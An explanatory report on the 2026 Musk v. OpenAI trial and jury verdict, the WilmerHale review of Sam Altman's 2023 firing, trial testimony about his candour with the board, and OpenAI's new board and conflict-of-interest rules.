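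The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk relied partly on texts from 2015, described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), to argue that his gifts had a specific purpose. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman told him of plans for a "pure play" nonprofit. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had understood the donors' intentions in much the same way. When Altman told Microsoft about a new commercial venture in March 2018, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back" (Gonzalez Rogers quotes the email in her January ruling).

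OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given the money without conditions, and that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth about $200 billion. A stake that large is a good answer to the charge that Altman and Brockman had stripped the charity of its assets, but not to the charge about openness. If Musk gave the money so that research would be published, the nonprofit's wealth cannot make up for unpublished research.

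If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

### The verdict of May 18, 2026

The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. The statute of limitations allowed three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued on August 5, 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 5, 2021, for the first claim and August 5, 2022, for the second. For Microsoft, which Musk sued later, the cut-off date was November 14, 2021. A claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before its cut-off date that he could bring it.

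Evidence from years earlier therefore counted against Musk, even when it made OpenAI look bad. Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit company. In September 2020, after Microsoft got its exclusive license to GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He alleged nearly the same thing in 2024, although his first complaint presented the GPT-3 license as consistent with the Founding Agreement.

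Musk replied that the earlier deals had not troubled him and that he recognized the breach only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. His lawyer called that deal a "horse of a different color". The argument had some support. The 2023 deal was five times the size of the one before it, and Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was or that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved to the company. But the deadline did not depend on Musk knowing every detail. He knew that OpenAI had a for-profit company, that Microsoft had invested in it and that it had stopped sharing some of its technology. He had complained about this publicly almost a year before the first cut-off date.

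On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims against OpenAI had been filed too late. The claim against Microsoft also failed, because it depended on the alleged breach of trust. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

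The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk or whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. Following the verdict form, the jurors skipped those questions once they found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Both sides then made claims that went beyond the jury's findings. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", referring to xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

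Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers suggested this would be difficult because the date by which he should have known is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling on an appeal.

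## The review of Altman's firing and the new board

On March 8, 2024, eight days after Musk sued, OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had finished its review of Altman's firing. Altman returned to the board the same day. "I'm pleased this whole thing is over," he told reporters.

### How the review worked

Taylor and Summers, who made up the Special Committee, interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale in December 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Over the next three months the firm read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the prior board and other witnesses. It examined the complaints that had reached the prior board and other issues it found, and briefed the committee several times. The committee then recommended that the full board endorse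 the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, which it did. OpenAI published a summary of a few hundred words and said it would release nothing more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024).

The committee's independence was open to question because Altman, whose firing was under review, had suggested both of its members for the board. During the talks over his return, he proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, according to court filings described by GeekWire. Microsoft's executives were also discussing candidates, and Scott, its technology chief, offered half-seriously to quit for six months and take a seat himself. The outgoing directors did agree to the new board.

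Taylor and Summers also held two of the three votes on the board that received their recommendation. D'Angelo, who had supported Altman's removal in November, held the third. He joined them in a unanimous statement that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo's support counts in Altman's favor because he knew the prior board's reasons firsthand.

According to Axios, Altman's critics also worried that current employees might not speak freely unless the lawyers promised them confidentiality. OpenAI wrote that many employees had cooperated, but it did not say on what terms.

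### What WilmerHale found

Only OpenAI's own summary of the findings is public. Its central finding is that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the firing. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the breakdown. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, Taylor told reporters that the board had also lost trust in Brockman, although the published summary mentions only Altman.

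WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of November 17, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means only that the directors had published their real reasons for firing Altman. It does not establish whether they were right about him.

The firing had led to speculation that Altman had done something alarming. WilmerHale found that worries about OpenAI's finances, the speed of its work, or the safety and security of its products had not driven the decision. Nor had concern about what the company had told its investors, customers and partners. The cause was therefore not a dangerous new model or false accounts. But this finding does not rule out Altman's statements to the board, which the directors had complained about in public. It also does not rule out his personal investments, because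 it refers only to OpenAI's finances.

The firm was more critical of how the directors had fired Altman. They acted on an "abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no notice, and did not make a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns. Microsoft learned of the firing one minute before the public did. The directors thought removing Altman would ease management problems and did not expect it to destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that the review found the directors had acted in good faith, but OpenAI left that phrase out of the summary.

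WilmerHale concluded that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". In other words, the board was allowed to dismiss him but did not have to, which is true of most decisions a board makes about a chief executive. Gerut took the conclusion to mean that the board should not have fired Altman, but that reading would make it close to a contradiction. The conclusion was convenient for everyone involved, because it meant that the directors were entitled to fire Altman on November 17 and that OpenAI was entitled to take him back four days later.

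WilmerHale's conclusion does not settle whether Altman misled the board. Directors may dismiss an honest chief executive they no longer trust, or keep one who has misled them if they think the matter was minor or the person too valuable to lose. The conclusion would imply that WilmerHale found no serious lies only if the firm held that such lies always require dismissal, and OpenAI did not publish the standard the firm used.

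### Objections and replies

Toner and McCauley responded to the announcement with a joint statement: "As we told the investigators, deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable." WilmerHale had therefore heard the accusation from two of the four directors who removed Altman, but OpenAI published no finding on it.

In May 2024, Toner gave more detail on a podcast, The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases engaged in "outright lying to the board", Fortune (2024) reported. A second Fortune (2024) article lists her main examples. She said that OpenAI released ChatGPT without warning the board, and that Altman claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he gave them inaccurate information "on multiple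 occasions" about the company's formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist to an essay that Toner and McCauley had published there. They did not accept the essay's claims and said that both women had given the review "ample input". They reasonably pointed out that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This makes the failure to tell the board less serious, but it does not contradict Toner's account. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported the remark. Altman's behavior toward the board that had just reinstated him is weak evidence of how he treated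 the previous board.

The two men also overstated the review's findings. They wrote that it had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, but the sentence they quoted in support was about the prior board's motives. Toner's complaint was that Altman had misinformed the board, not that a product was unsafe.

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the review had not produced a written report, according to a summary by Tech Brew. This is consistent with OpenAI's announcement, which describes briefings and findings but doesn't mention a report. WilmerHale's lawyers have defended their work as independent and careful. But if they never wrote it up, it would be hard to check, because later directors and regulators would have no full account of how they weighed the evidence against Altman.

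### The testimony of May 2026

At the trial of Musk's claims, four people who had worked closely with Altman testified about what had gone wrong. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 2023 memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year and spent months gathering evidence (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). So although the directors fired Altman in a hurry, the concerns behind the firing were not new. Sutskever later signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he feared that OpenAI would otherwise collapse.

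Toner said the firing had "no one single cause" but followed "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight. She also cited complaints from two members of his inner management team and "his manipulation of board processes", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley gave much the same reasons. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had also heard that other people at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty. Jurors heard this described as part of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

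Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing better. Her position shows how WilmerHale could accept that the board had real grounds for distrust and still conclude that it did not have to remove him.

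The most specific example also came from Murati, who said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered, "No." She said she had checked with a colleague, whose account differed from his, according to Reuters reports quoted by Lenz, a site that analyzes disputed claims. Musk's lawyers said the model was GPT-4 Turbo and was released without a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they paid as an expert on nonprofits, assumed the accusation was true and testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

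This evidence makes WilmerHale's finding about product safety look narrow. The directors may well not have feared a particular product, as the firm found, but they could not supervise safety if Altman gave them false information about it. Sutskever testified that he thought Altman's conduct was wrong for a company developing such powerful technology, so for him at least, the concern about honesty was partly about safety.

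Altman denied the charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, attributing the dispute partly to "misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo then asked whether he had misled people in business. Altman first called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and, when pressed, said, "I do not think so," Hairsine reported for DW. His statement about the board concerns his intentions, but he could have misled the directors unintentionally, and a series of misunderstandings could still have left them unable to do their job.

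The four accounts support one another, but they are not fully independent. Toner said the decision to remove Altman started when Sutskever came to the directors with his concerns, so some of what she and McCauley believed came from him. Murati now runs a rival AI company. Sutskever, however, had little to gain by hurting OpenAI, since he valued his stake in it at about $7 billion. He also supported its defense by testifying that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit.

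One of Toner's examples also changed a little. In 2024 she said the board had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". In her deposition she said she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. In both versions, the board learned of ChatGPT from someone other than Altman. Zilis, who was a director at the time but has four children with Musk, also testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication.

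The jury made no finding about Altman's honesty, because it decided the case on the filing deadlines. The testimony establishes that senior executives accused him of dishonesty, as did directors who had lost a power struggle. The published summary gave no indication that executives had made the accusation.

### The new directors and rules

The board grew from three members to seven on March 8. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, had led the University of California, San Francisco, and then the Gates Foundation. Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony and had represented President Bill Clinton as a private lawyer. Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart and had earlier run the Facebook app. Altman took the fourth new seat, but Brockman did not return to the board.

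The three women had run and advised large organizations, but none of their biographies in OpenAI (2024) mentions work on AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's reinstatement lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. Altman's return to the board worried his critics, who thought it would make employees less willing to raise concerns. He had only one of the seven votes, but he now sat on the board that could dismiss him.

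The board also adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. It set up several committees, including one on mission and strategy, and an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addressed a weakness, since in 2023 the board had depended on executives approaching directors privately. The effect of the other measures was harder to judge because OpenAI did not publish the text of the guidelines or the policy. WIRED had also reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had stopped giving out its governing documents, so outsiders could not easily compare the new rules with the old ones.

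Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. Taylor was still chairman when he testified in May 2026. Summers resigned in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Bloomberg Government's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025).

The conflict-of-interest policy has come under the most scrutiny, because Altman has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI. Musk's lawyers named the payments company Stripe, the chip designer Cerebras and the nuclear fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. The 2019 rules on directors' financial stakes were written for people who owned part of OpenAI, but someone with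 no shares in it could still profit if OpenAI overpaid or invested in a company he partly owned.

On May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about this risk. Its chairman, James Comer, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion, a company in which he had invested $375 million of his own money in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Some employees reportedly stayed out of an internal discussion of the proposal because they feared their messages might end up in court. Comer also noted that Brockman held stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund.

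According to the same newspaper report, the prior board had asked Altman to step down partly because it knew so little about his investments. If so, that motive was not among the concerns WilmerHale had ruled out. Comer wrote that the new board had responded by creating an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, but that OpenAI had not disclosed the details. He asked for a briefing on the committee by May 22, along with all documents about it and every conflict-of-interest policy OpenAI had used since 2015, which would include the one it strengthened in March 2024.
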